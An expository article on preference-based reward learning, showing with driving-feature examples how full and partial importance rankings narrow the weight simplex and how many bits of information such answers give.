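# How much a ranking of feature importance narrows the set of possible reward functions

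## What are the candidate reward functions, and how can a set of them be measured?

A reward function assigns a number to each possible behaviour of a robot or software agent, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers use it to specify the machine's goal, and a planning or learning algorithm then looks for behaviour with a high score. Few people can write a reward function that captures everything they care about in a task like driving, so researchers in reward learning try to infer it from people's actions and answers.

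Demonstrations are often a poor source of information about a person's reward function. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that people struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints, and cites evidence that they want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Simple questions are easier for people to answer. A person can say which properties of a drive matter most, or watch two drives and choose one. Either answer rules out some reward functions. The size of the remaining set is a geometric quantity, which is well defined once we specify the candidates and how to measure a set of them.

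### A reward as a weighted sum

Suppose a passenger wants to teach an autonomous car how to drive. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of driving, and a feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. This example uses three features: speed, lane keeping (how close the car stays to the centre of its lane) and distance to other cars. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values are better.

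A linear reward multiplies every feature by a weight, the number that sets how much the feature counts, and adds up the results:

reward = w₁ × speed + w₂ × lane keeping + w₃ × distance to other cars

A passenger with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 cares most about distance and least about speed. Here is how that passenger would score a fast drive that passes close to other cars (A) and a slow one that stays clear of them (B).

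| | Weight | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lane keeping | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Distance to other cars | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.16 |

B wins by 0.16. The three feature entries in the last column make up the feature difference. For given weights, the choice depends only on this difference, because the sign of its weighted sum determines the winner. The learning program can compute the features itself, but it has to learn the weights.

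Published driving studies use slightly longer lists of features. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) adds a fourth feature, the car's heading, to the three above. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses seven, including a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for driving backwards.

A weighted sum treats each extra bit of speed as worth the same as the last, so it cannot represent a passenger who likes 100 km/h and dislikes both 80 and 120 unless someone adds a feature such as "closeness to 100". Bıyık considers linearity a strong assumption and drops it in part of the thesis. In the thesis's robot mini-golf study, users gave different scores to eight targets. The shots that maximised a linear reward always landed near the corners of the region the robot could reach, and a more flexible model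 predicted users' choices better after the same 15 questions. A share of the linear rewards is therefore a share of a restricted family, and no answer can recover a preference that lies outside it.

### Only the proportions between the weights count

Doubling the passenger's weights to 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 also doubles the rewards, to 1.02 and 1.34, so B still has the higher reward. Multiplying the weights by any positive number preserves the ranking of any two trajectories, so if the passenger answers without error, no choice can distinguish the original weights from the multiplied ones. Geometrically, a weight list is an arrow from the origin, and only its direction affects the choices. The weights should therefore be normalised before a set of rewards is measured, so that arrows of different lengths in the same direction count as one reward.

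Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several merits and drawbacks, usually require weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The set of all such lists of weights is the weight simplex. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) follows this convention, after reversing criteria where necessary so that more of each is better.

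Robotics researchers more often allow negative weights and limit the length of the arrow (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Bıyık and Sadigh cap the length at 1, as do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) in *Asking Smarter Questions*, so their candidates fill a ball. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), the weights have length exactly 1 when the experimenters compare learned weights with true ones, which leaves only the ball's surface. An error-free answer that agrees with one arrow agrees with every shorter arrow in the same direction, so the arrows that agree with it make up the same fraction of the ball as of its surface, provided that probability is spread evenly over each.

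Working on the simplex assumes that we already know the sign of every weight, that is, whether the person wants more or less of each feature. The non-negative weight lists fill one eighth of the ball with three features, and 1/2ⁿ of it with n features. The assumption seems safe for distance to other cars but less so for speed, since some passengers would like a slow car.

The arrow's length matters again once people make mistakes. In the usual model, which *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) also uses, the probability of choosing a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. With the weights in the table, the passenger picks B only 54% of the time. Multiplying all three weights by ten raises this to 83%. The passenger's tastes are the same, but the longer arrow means that the passenger chooses more reliably. The paper represents reliability with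 a separate number, the rationality coefficient, which multiplies the reward, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling every weight.

### The simplex as a triangle

Three non-negative weights that add up to one can be drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one feature, so a passenger at the speed corner, with weights 1, 0 and 0, cares only about speed. Speed has no weight along the side opposite that corner. Equal weights lie at the centre. A feature's weight at any point is the point's distance from the side opposite that feature's corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. The passenger with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 is therefore halfway between the distance corner and the side opposite it, and a little nearer to the lane-keeping corner than to the speed corner.

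With two features the simplex is a line segment, and with four it is a solid tetrahedron. In general, n features give a shape of n − 1 dimensions, because the weights sum to 1 and so the last weight is determined by the others. The simplex for ten features is impossible to picture, but its corners, sides and centre mean the same things as in the triangle.

### What an answer does to the triangle

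The statement "speed matters more than lane keeping" means w₁ > w₂, or w₁ − w₂ > 0. On the triangle, the weight lists with w₁ = w₂ form a straight line from the distance corner to the middle of the opposite side. The weight lists that satisfy the statement are those on the speed side of that line.

A region like this is a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. To define one, we fix one number per feature, multiply each weight by its number, add the results, and keep the weight lists whose total is positive. For "speed matters more than lane keeping", the numbers are 1, −1 and 0. This statement defines a halfspace because the weights are non-negative. If weights could be negative, a passenger who strongly wanted a slow car would also care more about speed than about lane keeping, so the statement would have to compare the weights' absolute values. The weight lists that fit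 would then form two opposite wedges instead of a halfspace.

A choice between trajectories also gives a halfspace, with the feature difference supplying the numbers. Bıyık and Sadigh write the condition in this form: a person who prefers A has weights for which the weighted sum of the feature differences is positive. When the passenger in the example picks B, the weights must satisfy

0.6w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.5w₃ < 0

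The boundary is again a straight line. It crosses the side between speed and lane keeping where speed has one seventh of the weight, and the side between speed and distance where speed has five elevenths. The corner beyond the line is excluded, along with all the lists that give speed far more weight than the other two features.

The two kinds of answer are statements about importance ("speed matters more than lane keeping") and choices between trajectories ("I prefer B to A"). Both cut the same triangle. A statement that one feature outweighs another always cuts along the line where those two weights are equal, so three features allow only three such cuts. A choice between trajectories can cut almost anywhere, depending on the two trajectories. Sometimes the cuts coincide. If A gains 0.3 in speed over B, loses 0.3 in lane keeping and keeps the same distance to other cars, then preferring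 A is equivalent to saying that speed matters more than lane keeping. If A is better than B on all three features, choosing A rules out nothing, because every weight list on the simplex already favours A.

Importance in this sense depends only on the weights. Basu and colleagues studied a related question by asking people which of two trajectories they preferred, and then which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model of the answer multiplies a feature's weight by the size of the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. In the table, speed contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the gap in reward and lane keeping only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, although lane keeping has the larger weight. The passenger could truthfully say both that speed did more to separate these two drives and that lane keeping matters more in general. The general statement also depends on how each feature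 is scaled. If speed ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would have to shrink tenfold to leave the reward unchanged.

### Prior, share kept and bits

A triangle contains infinitely many points before and after a cut, so counting points can't measure how much was removed. Area works for a triangle, but the general case requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any answer is given. The share kept by an answer is the total prior probability of the weight lists that agree with it. Decision analysts already compute this number as the pairwise winning index, which Arcidiacono and colleagues define as the probability that one option beats another across the weight space.

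When we know nothing about a person's preferences, the common choice on the simplex is a uniform prior, which gives equal areas equal probability. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes how to draw from it. For three features, two random numbers between 0 and 1 split that interval into three pieces, whose lengths are the weights. For example, 0.2 and 0.5 give the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing each of three random numbers by their sum does not give a uniform prior, because it makes lists of weights near the centre of the triangle 27 times as common as lists near a corner.

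For weights that can be positive or negative, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) treats a uniform prior on the ball as the natural choice. Even for non-negative weights, this prior differs from a uniform prior on the triangle. A small patch at the centre of the triangle covers about five times as many directions from the origin as an equal patch at a corner, so the ball's prior puts more probability near equal weights. Both priors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the features' labels does not change them.

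Exchangeability is enough to measure the first statement, that speed matters more than lane keeping. Swapping the two labels turns the statement into its opposite, so both must have the same probability, and each keeps half of the set. After many answers the remaining share is tiny, so it is easier to count how many times the set has been halved. The number of bits in an answer is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share it keeps, so an answer that keeps half is worth one bit, a quarter two bits, and a thousandth about ten.

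Shares can be multiplied, and bits added, only when each later share is a fraction of what the earlier answers left. Suppose the passenger says that speed matters more than lane keeping, and then that speed matters more than distance to other cars. Each statement alone keeps half the triangle and is worth one bit. Together they say that speed has the largest weight. By symmetry, each of the three features has the largest weight in a third of the triangle, so the two statements together keep a third and are worth 1.58 bits, not two. The first statement had already removed half the triangle, mostly where speed has little weight, so the second kept two thirds of the remainder and added only 0.58 bits. A later answer can also add no bits, as when a passenger who has put speed above lane keeping, and lane keeping above distance, then puts speed above distance.

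Before the answer comes, nobody knows which share it will keep. The average number of bits, with each possible answer weighted by its probability, is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty due to Claude Shannon. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question have probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a yes-or-no question is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely. A single answer can give more than that if it is unlikely. For example, when one answer has a probability of 90%, it gives only 0.15 bits and the other gives 3.32, so the average is 0.47.

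Entropy also applies to the weights themselves. For a uniform distribution it is the base-2 logarithm of the region's volume, so an error-free answer that halves the region lowers the entropy by one bit, in agreement with the share kept. Entropy is more useful than the share kept when answers can be wrong. If a passenger picks B 54% of the time, that choice doesn't rule out any weights. It makes some weight lists slightly more probable and others slightly less, so it doesn't split the region into two parts that could be measured. The fall in entropy can still be calculated. Bıyık and colleagues and Merker and colleagues select the next question to maximise the expected fall, called the information gain. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had instead maximised the volume that each question removes.

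## How much of the space does a full ranking leave?

Ranking all n features from most to least important leaves 1/n! of the weight simplex, where n! (n factorial) is 1 × 2 × … × n, the number of ways to order n things. The passenger with weights 0.2 for speed, 0.3 for lane keeping and 0.5 for distance would rank distance first, lane keeping second and speed third. Three features have six possible rankings, so this ranking leaves a sixth of the triangle. With ten features, a ranking leaves about one part in 3.6 million.

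The weight lists that agree with one ranking form a ranking cell. On the triangle, the three lines where two weights are equal cross at the centre and make six smaller triangles of equal area, one for each ranking. The cells are also equal in size in any number of dimensions. Symmetry is enough to prove this, with very few assumptions about the prior. A geometric proof requires a uniform prior, but it also gives the corners of the cell, and from those its centre.

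### The proof by symmetry

All n! cells have the same volume. Relabelling the features can turn any ranking into any other. For example, swapping the labels "speed" and "distance" turns "distance, lane keeping, speed" into "speed, lane keeping, distance". On the triangle, this swap is a reflection that exchanges the two features' weights at every point. Every relabelling is a rotation or reflection, so it preserves volume and maps one ranking's cell exactly onto the other's.

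The cells together fill the simplex, except for the lists in which two weights are equal. On the triangle, those lists lie on three lines, which have no area. With n features, they lie on n(n − 1)/2 flat slices, which have one dimension fewer than the simplex and therefore no volume. The n! cells are equal in size, so each holds 1/n! of the simplex.

The same division appears in research on voting. Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, study bodies whose members hold different shares of the votes. They draw the shares uniformly from the simplex and split the simplex into n! parts, one for each ranking of the n members by share.

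The symmetry proof relies only on the facts that relabelling the features does not change volume and that ties have zero volume. Any exchangeable prior in which ties have probability zero therefore also gives each ranking a share of 1/n!. Examples include the uniform prior on the ball, restricted to non-negative weights, and the prior produced by dividing random numbers by their sum, which concentrates the weights towards the centre equally in all six cells. A prior that favours particular features is not exchangeable and gives some rankings larger shares than others.

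The condition on ties matters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the passenger gives all three features the same weight, and the prior is otherwise uniform. This prior is exchangeable, but each strict ranking has a probability of 15% instead of 16.7%. In a more extreme case, the passenger cares about only one feature, and each feature is equally likely to be the one. The other two then tie at zero, so no strict ranking of all three can be right. Something like this is plausible when an engineer writes a long list of features and the passenger is indifferent to most of them.

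Olson, in *The Centroid Extension to AHP*, considers someone who ranks A above B and C and reports a tie between B and C. If the tie means exactly equal weights, the remaining weight lists form a line segment from (1, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This segment has no area, so under a uniform prior the answer would give infinitely many bits of information. Someone who calls two features equally important probably means that their weights are close, and the share of the space that remains then depends on how close.

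### The corners of the cell and the proof by geometry

It helps to number the features by rank, so that w₁ is now the largest weight and wₙ the smallest. The cell then has n corners, one for each k from 1 to n. At corner k, the top k features share the weight equally, with 1/k each, and the others have zero weight. For the passenger's ranking, the three corners are the distance corner of the triangle, the midpoint of the side between distance and lane keeping, and the centre of the triangle.

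Every ranked weight list is a mixture of these corners. The proportion of corner k in the mixture is

dₖ = k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)

where wₙ₊₁ counts as zero. None of these proportions is negative, because the weights are in descending order, and they add up to w₁ + … + wₙ, which is 1. The passenger's ranked weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give proportions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With three features, the proportions turn back into weights as follows:

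w₁ = d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
w₂ = d₂/2 + d₃/3
w₃ = d₃/3

For the passenger, w₁ is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, as it should be.

The proportions are non-negative and add up to one, so they range over a full simplex, which the equations shrink onto one ranking cell. The determinant of the coefficient matrix is the factor by which the volume changes. The matrix is triangular, with zeros below the diagonal, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With n features, it is 1 × 1/2 × … × 1/n = 1/n!. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, gets the corners from a similar matrix, by taking a triangle of ones and dividing each column by its sum.

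The determinant applies to n-dimensional volume, but the simplex has only n − 1 dimensions. Joining every point of the simplex to the origin makes an n-dimensional pyramid with the simplex as its base. The ranking cell is the base of a thinner pyramid inside it. The matrix maps the large pyramid onto the thin one, so the large one has n! times the volume. The two pyramids have the same height because their bases lie in the same plane, so the simplex is also n! times as large as the ranking cell. *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (2019) gives the volume of the simplex for n weights as √n/(n − 1)!. With three features, the simplex is a triangle with an area of 0.866, and each of the six ranking cells has an area of 0.144.

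The corners also make it easy to check whether a ranking settles a choice between two trajectories. The gap between their linear rewards is largest and smallest at corners of the cell, so only n points need checking. For the fast drive A and the slow drive B, B's lead over A at the three corners of the passenger's cell is 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Everyone who ranks distance first, lane keeping second and speed third therefore prefers B, whatever their weights.

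### How the number of bits grows

| Features | Possible rankings | Share kept | Bits | Bits per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.83% | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.020% | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1 in 3.6 million | 21.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 2.4 billion billion | 61.1 | 3.1 |

Every ranking leaves the same share of the space, so the bits in the table are both the information an actual ranking gives and the information we should expect before we know the ranking.

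The last column rises because each new feature has more possible positions in the ranking. Suppose the passenger has ranked nine features and adds a tenth. It can go above all of them, below all of them or into any of the eight gaps between them. Under an exchangeable prior these ten positions are equally likely, so placing the feature gives log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The second feature gave 1 bit and the third 1.6. The total for n features is therefore log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 + … + log₂ n.

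Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, gives this sum without adding up the terms:

log₂ n! ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n + ½ log₂(2πn)

For ten features, this is 33.2 − 14.4 + 3.0 = 21.8 bits. The first term is the information the ranking would contain if every feature had n possible positions. The second corrects for the earlier features having fewer positions, and equals log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, per feature. The third is a small adjustment. The total therefore grows somewhat faster than the number of features. Doubling the number of features in a long list raises the average by nearly one bit per feature, and going from ten to twenty raises it by 0.9.

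### The centre of the cell

A planning algorithm needs a single list of weights, but a ranking leaves a cell containing many possible lists. One natural choice is the centre of the cell, which is the average of all the lists in it under a uniform prior. Decision analysts call these rank order centroid weights.

With two features the calculation is very short. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, notes that the larger weight lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so its average is 0.75 and the other weight's is 0.25. With more features, the centre is the average of the cell's n corners, as it is for a triangle. The feature in position j has no weight at the first j − 1 corners, then 1/j at corner j, 1/(j + 1) at the next and so on down to 1/n. Its average weight is therefore

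(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three features:

- top feature: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18 = 0.611
- middle feature: (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18 = 0.278
- bottom feature: (1/3)/3 = 2/18 = 0.111

The passenger's own weights, in the same order, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the centre overstates the importance of distance and understates that of speed. Other people with the same ranking have weights much further from the centre. The top weight can be anything from 1/3 to 1. It exceeds 1/2 in three quarters of the cell, according to a formula that Boratyn and colleagues derive for the spread of each ranked weight.

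The weights at the centre become very unequal as the list gets longer. Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) tabulate them for up to ten features in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*. With ten features, the top weight is 0.293 and the bottom one is 0.010. With twenty, the top weight is 72 times the bottom one.

Olson gives an example with seven criteria for judging computer stores. The comparison weights come from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people judge how many times more important one criterion is than another. Both columns below rank the criteria in the same order.

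| Criterion | Weight from ratio judgements | Weight at the centre of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.366 | 0.370 |
| Selection | 0.281 | 0.228 |
| Price | 0.218 | 0.156 |
| Recommended | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Attention | 0.030 | 0.073 |
| Atmosphere | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| Attitude | 0.027 | 0.020 |

The top weights almost coincide. But in the ratio judgements the weight falls by more than three quarters after price, while at the centre the weights decline gradually. No formula based on rank alone could have found that drop, because a ranking contains no information about where the large gaps are.

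Several people arrived at the formula separately. *Sensitivity analysis in discrete multiple criteria decision problems* (Rietveld and Janssen, 1989), a study of where to put nuclear power plants in the Netherlands, traces it to a 1984 paper by Rietveld and describes it as the expected weights when every list that fits the ranking is equally probable. Solymosi and Dombi (1986) called their version "centralized weights" in *A method for determining the weights of criteria*. According to Olson, they averaged the corners of the remaining region and let the decision maker add further preferences until the weights seemed acceptable. Later writers often credit Barron (1992) instead. *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) does so, and notes that the decision method SMARTER uses these weights.

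The centre minimises the average squared error over the cell. Llamazares quotes a similar result, for the scores that the weights produce, from Kunsch and Ishizaka (2019), *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis*. Olson and Roszkowska both justify the centre as the choice that minimises the maximum error, but this is true only for two features, not for three. With three features, the top weight lies between 1/3 and 1. The centre's estimate of 0.611 can therefore be wrong by as much as 0.389, while an estimate of 0.667 can never be wrong by more than 0.333.

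That property depends on the uniform prior, and so does the centre itself. Danielson and Ekenberg also simulated decision makers whose weights were independent random numbers divided by their sum. Each ranking still leaves 1/n! of the prior probability, because this prior is also exchangeable, but the average weights are more even, close to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 for three features. Tests of centroid weights have given mixed results. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* reports that they choose between options better than other rank formulas do, while in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* a different formula came closest to real people's weights.

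### When the signs are unknown

If weights can be negative, an importance ranking orders features by the magnitude of their weights. A passenger with weights of −0.8 for speed, 0.5 for distance and 0.3 for lane keeping would therefore rank speed first.

The symmetry proof still works for a ranking of magnitudes. The uniform prior on the ball is exchangeable and two magnitudes tie with probability zero, so the ranking leaves 1/n! of the ball. But the remaining set now consists of 2ⁿ separate pieces, one for each combination of plus and minus signs. Every list of weights in the set has an opposite with all its signs reversed, so the average is zero for every feature. The centroid is therefore a useful guess at the weights only once the signs are known.

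Suppose each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus, whatever the magnitudes and the other signs. Learning a sign then halves the set, so n signs add n bits. The ranking and the signs together leave 1/(2ⁿ n!) of the space.

A cube centred on the origin shows the division for three features. Each direction from the origin meets the surface at one point, and the face it meets determines which feature has the largest magnitude and its sign. On each face, two lines through the middle, parallel to the edges, separate the signs of the other two features, and the two diagonals separate the points where one of those features has the larger magnitude from the points where the other does. These four lines cut the face into eight equal triangles, so the whole cube has 48, or 2³ × 3!.

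With seven features there are 128 combinations of signs and 5,040 rankings, so a ranking with signs leaves 1 part in 645,120 of the space. That is 19.3 bits of information, 12.3 from the ranking and 7 from the signs. Signs provide more than half of the bits for three features but only a quarter for twenty, because each new feature's sign adds one bit, while its place in the ranking adds more bits than the previous feature's did.

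For many driving features, it is a poor assumption that plus and minus signs are equally likely. If 95% of passengers want more distance to other cars, learning the sign for that feature gives only 0.29 bits on average. Signs that are already known add no information, so if six of seven signs are known and the sign for speed is equally likely to be plus or minus, the ranking and the signs together give 13.3 bits and leave 1 part in 10,080 of the space.

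## How much does a partial ranking leave, and which pair should be asked about next?

A passenger may know that distance to other cars matters most but not whether heading matters more than lane keeping. This answer gives a partial order, a set of "matters more than" statements that leaves some pairs of features unordered. The order also includes whatever follows from these statements. If another passenger puts distance above lane keeping and lane keeping above heading, then distance is also above heading.

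A partial order leaves e/n! of the weight simplex, where e is the number of full rankings that agree with it, called its linear extensions. Every weight list without ties lies in exactly one ranking cell, and it satisfies the passenger's statements exactly when its ranking does. The remaining region therefore consists of e whole cells, each holding 1/n! of the prior probability under the same conditions on the prior as for full rankings.

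On the triangle for three features, "speed matters more than lane keeping" leaves three of the six small triangles, and "speed matters most" leaves two.

### The same share in a cube

Researchers who study partial orders usually measure this share in a cube. Each of the n features gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and these numbers are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional cube. The points whose coordinates agree with the partial order form the order polytope, a flat-sided solid that Richard Stanley studied in the 1980s. *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* (Aires, 2026) defines it by requiring, for each statement in the partial order, that the lower feature's coordinate not exceed the higher feature's.

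The n! rankings cut the cube into n! pieces of equal volume, again by symmetry. The cube has volume 1, so the order polytope has volume e/n!, which equals the share of the simplex that the partial ranking leaves. The two agree because dividing a point's coordinates by their sum turns the point into a weight list without changing the ranking of the features.

The cube also gives each feature's average position, counted from the bottom, over all the rankings that agree with the order. This position is n + 1 times the feature's average coordinate in the polytope. If the passenger has said only that speed matters more than lane keeping, the average coordinates are 2/3 for speed, 1/2 for distance and 1/3 for lane keeping. With three features, n + 1 is four, so the average positions are 2.67, 2 and 1.33.

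### Shares for common answers

Several kinds of partial answer have a simple formula:

- One feature outranks another: 1/2, by symmetry.
- One feature is the most important: 1/n, because each feature is equally likely to have the largest weight.
- The top k features in order: (n − k)!/n!, because only the other n − k features can still change places.
- The top k features as an unordered set: k!(n − k)!/n!, because the top k can also change places among themselves. This equals 1/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.
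- Tiers of importance: n₁! × n₂! × … /n!, where n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the tiers. Everything in a higher tier outranks everything in a lower one, and the order within each tier is unknown.

With ten features, the formulas give these figures:

| Answer | Rankings that agree | Share kept | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature outranks another | 1,814,400 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| Most important feature | 362,880 | 1/10 | 3.3 |
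| Most and least important features | 40,320 | 1/90 | 6.5 |
| Top three, unordered | 30,240 | 1/120 | 6.9 |
| Top five, unordered | 14,400 | 1/252 | 8.0 |
| Top three, in order | 5,040 | 1/720 | 9.5 |
| Tiers of three, four and three | 864 | 1/4,200 | 12.0 |
| Top five, in order | 120 | 1/30,240 | 14.9 |
| Full ranking | 1 | 1/3,628,800 | 21.8 |

Ranking only the top five of ten features gives more than two thirds of the bits in a full ranking, because the first choice is from ten candidates and the sixth from only five. Sorting the features into three tiers gives more than half, and the passenger never has to compare two features in the same tier. For a given number of tiers, the answer gives the most information when the tiers are as equal in size as possible.

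A passenger might also rank the comfort features and the safety features separately, without comparing the two groups. Two ranked lists of m and n features can interleave in C(m + n, m) ways. *Variance vs. Range for Linear Extensions* (Aires and Kahn, 2025) uses this count in its proofs. Dividing the count by (m + n)! gives a share of 1/(m! × n!), which is the product of the two lists' shares, so the bits from separate groups add exactly. Two lists of five features give 6.9 bits each, or 13.8 in total.

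The hook formula applies to tree-shaped orders, in which every feature has at most one feature directly above it. A feature's hook is the number of features below it, at any level, plus one for the feature itself. The order keeps a share of the simplex equal to 1 divided by the product of all the hooks. Suppose one of seven features matters most, two others come directly below it, and each of those two outranks two more. The hooks are 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the order keeps 1/63 of the simplex, or 80 of the 5,040 rankings.

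The formula works because a feature with hook h must have the largest weight in a group of h features, which happens with probability 1/h. These events are independent because learning which feature comes first in a group gives no information about the order of the others.

### Why the bits of successive statements do not simply add up

The share of rankings that a later statement keeps is the number left after it divided by the number left before it. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, writes this as e(P + xy)/e(P), where P is the existing order and xy is the new statement that x comes before y. After "speed above lane keeping", the statement "speed above distance" adds 0.58 bits, while the opposite answer, "distance above speed", would keep one third of the remaining rankings and add 1.58 bits.

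The overlap grows as the same feature wins more comparisons. If speed has already beaten k − 1 other features, a statement that it also beats a k-th leaves k/(k + 1) of the remaining rankings. With ten features, the ninth such statement leaves 90% of them and adds only 0.15 bits. All nine together give 3.3 bits, the same amount the passenger would have given by naming speed as the most important feature.

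Lawrence Shepp proved in 1982 that learning that speed outranks one feature never makes it less likely that speed outranks another, whatever is already known about the order. Statements that all rank the same feature above others therefore never provide more bits together than the sum of what each provides alone.

A second statement adds more information than it would on its own when the two statements together place one feature between two others. After "distance above lane keeping", lane keeping is more likely than not to be low in the ranking, so "lane keeping above heading" is a less likely answer. That answer keeps a third of the remaining rankings and adds 1.58 bits, compared with one bit on its own.

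### A worked example with five features

Suppose the five features are distance to other cars, lane keeping, speed, heading and a preference for the right-hand lane. The passenger makes four statements:

| Statement | Rankings left | Share of simplex | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 120 | 100% | |
| Distance above lane keeping | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Distance above speed | 40 | 33.3% | 0.58 |
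| Lane keeping above heading | 15 | 12.5% | 1.42 |
| Right-hand lane above speed | 9 | 7.5% | 0.74 |

The first three statements form a tree. Distance has three features below it, so its hook is 4. Lane keeping has a hook of 2, and the other hooks are 1. This leaves 1/8 of the rankings, or 15. The fourth statement puts a second feature directly above speed, so the hook formula no longer applies and we have to count the rankings.

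One way to count the complete rankings that fit a partial ranking is to build them from the top and record how many orders lead to each set of features. A feature can join the set only after every feature that the partial ranking places above it has joined. The number of ways to order a set is the sum, over each feature that could have joined last, of the number of ways to order the rest.

| Features placed so far | Ways to order them |
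|---|---|
| Distance | 1 |
| Right-hand lane | 1 |
| Distance, lane keeping | 1 |
| Distance, right-hand lane | 2 |
| Distance, lane keeping, heading | 1 |
| Distance, lane keeping, right-hand lane | 3 |
| Distance, right-hand lane, speed | 2 |
| All except speed | 4 |
| All except heading | 5 |
| All five | 9 |

For example, among distance, lane keeping and the right-hand lane, either lane keeping or the right-hand lane could come last. The other two can be ordered in two ways if lane keeping is last and in one way if the right-hand lane is last, which gives three orders in total. The count uses 11 of the 32 possible subsets, including the empty set, without listing any rankings.

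Under a uniform prior, the centre of the remaining region is the average of the centres of the nine cells, which gives weights of 0.39 for distance, 0.28 for the right-hand lane, 0.18 for lane keeping, 0.08 for speed and 0.07 for heading. The right-hand lane comes second, although the passenger said only that it outranks speed, because the calculation treats every comparison the passenger did not make as unknown. If the passenger said little about the right-hand lane because it hardly matters to them, 0.28 is far too high.

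### Counting in general

No known method is fast at counting the rankings for every partial order, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting a puzzle's solutions, when any proposed solution is quick to check. A fast method for counting the rankings would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula.

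The theorem does not establish how slow the best method must be. For many hard problems, researchers based such estimates on the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so estimates that rest on it no longer hold.

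None of this is an obstacle for the feature lists in published driving studies. The method in the table above, called dynamic programming, handles at most 2ⁿ subsets of n features. That is 1,024 subsets for ten features and about a million for twenty, whereas twenty features have 2.4 billion billion rankings. Forty features could require about a trillion subsets, and Kozma and Tan (2026), in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*, note that memory is often a worse problem than time. They give a method that uses little memory and takes time proportional to roughly 2.83ⁿ, compared with 4ⁿ for the older low-memory method. It sets aside the largest group of features in which no two have a known order, counts the orders of the rest by repeated halving, and then counts the ways to insert the group. An algorithm by Oka takes about 1.79ⁿ steps, but its memory use grows at a similar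 rate.

These are worst cases. If a partial ranking is built by stacking tiers and placing separate groups side by side, at any depth, the count needs only factorials and binomial coefficients. Counting is also quick when no large group of features is mutually unordered, because few subsets can occur. For a long list with neither kind of structure, random sampling can estimate the share.

### Choosing the next pair

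The best pair to ask about is the one that splits the remaining rankings most evenly. In the five-feature example, five pairs are still unordered:

| Pair | Rankings with the first feature higher | Rankings with the second feature higher | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, speed | 4 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Distance, right-hand lane | 6 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Lane keeping, right-hand lane | 3 | 6 | 0.92 |
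| Lane keeping, speed | 7 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Heading, right-hand lane | 1 | 8 | 0.50 |

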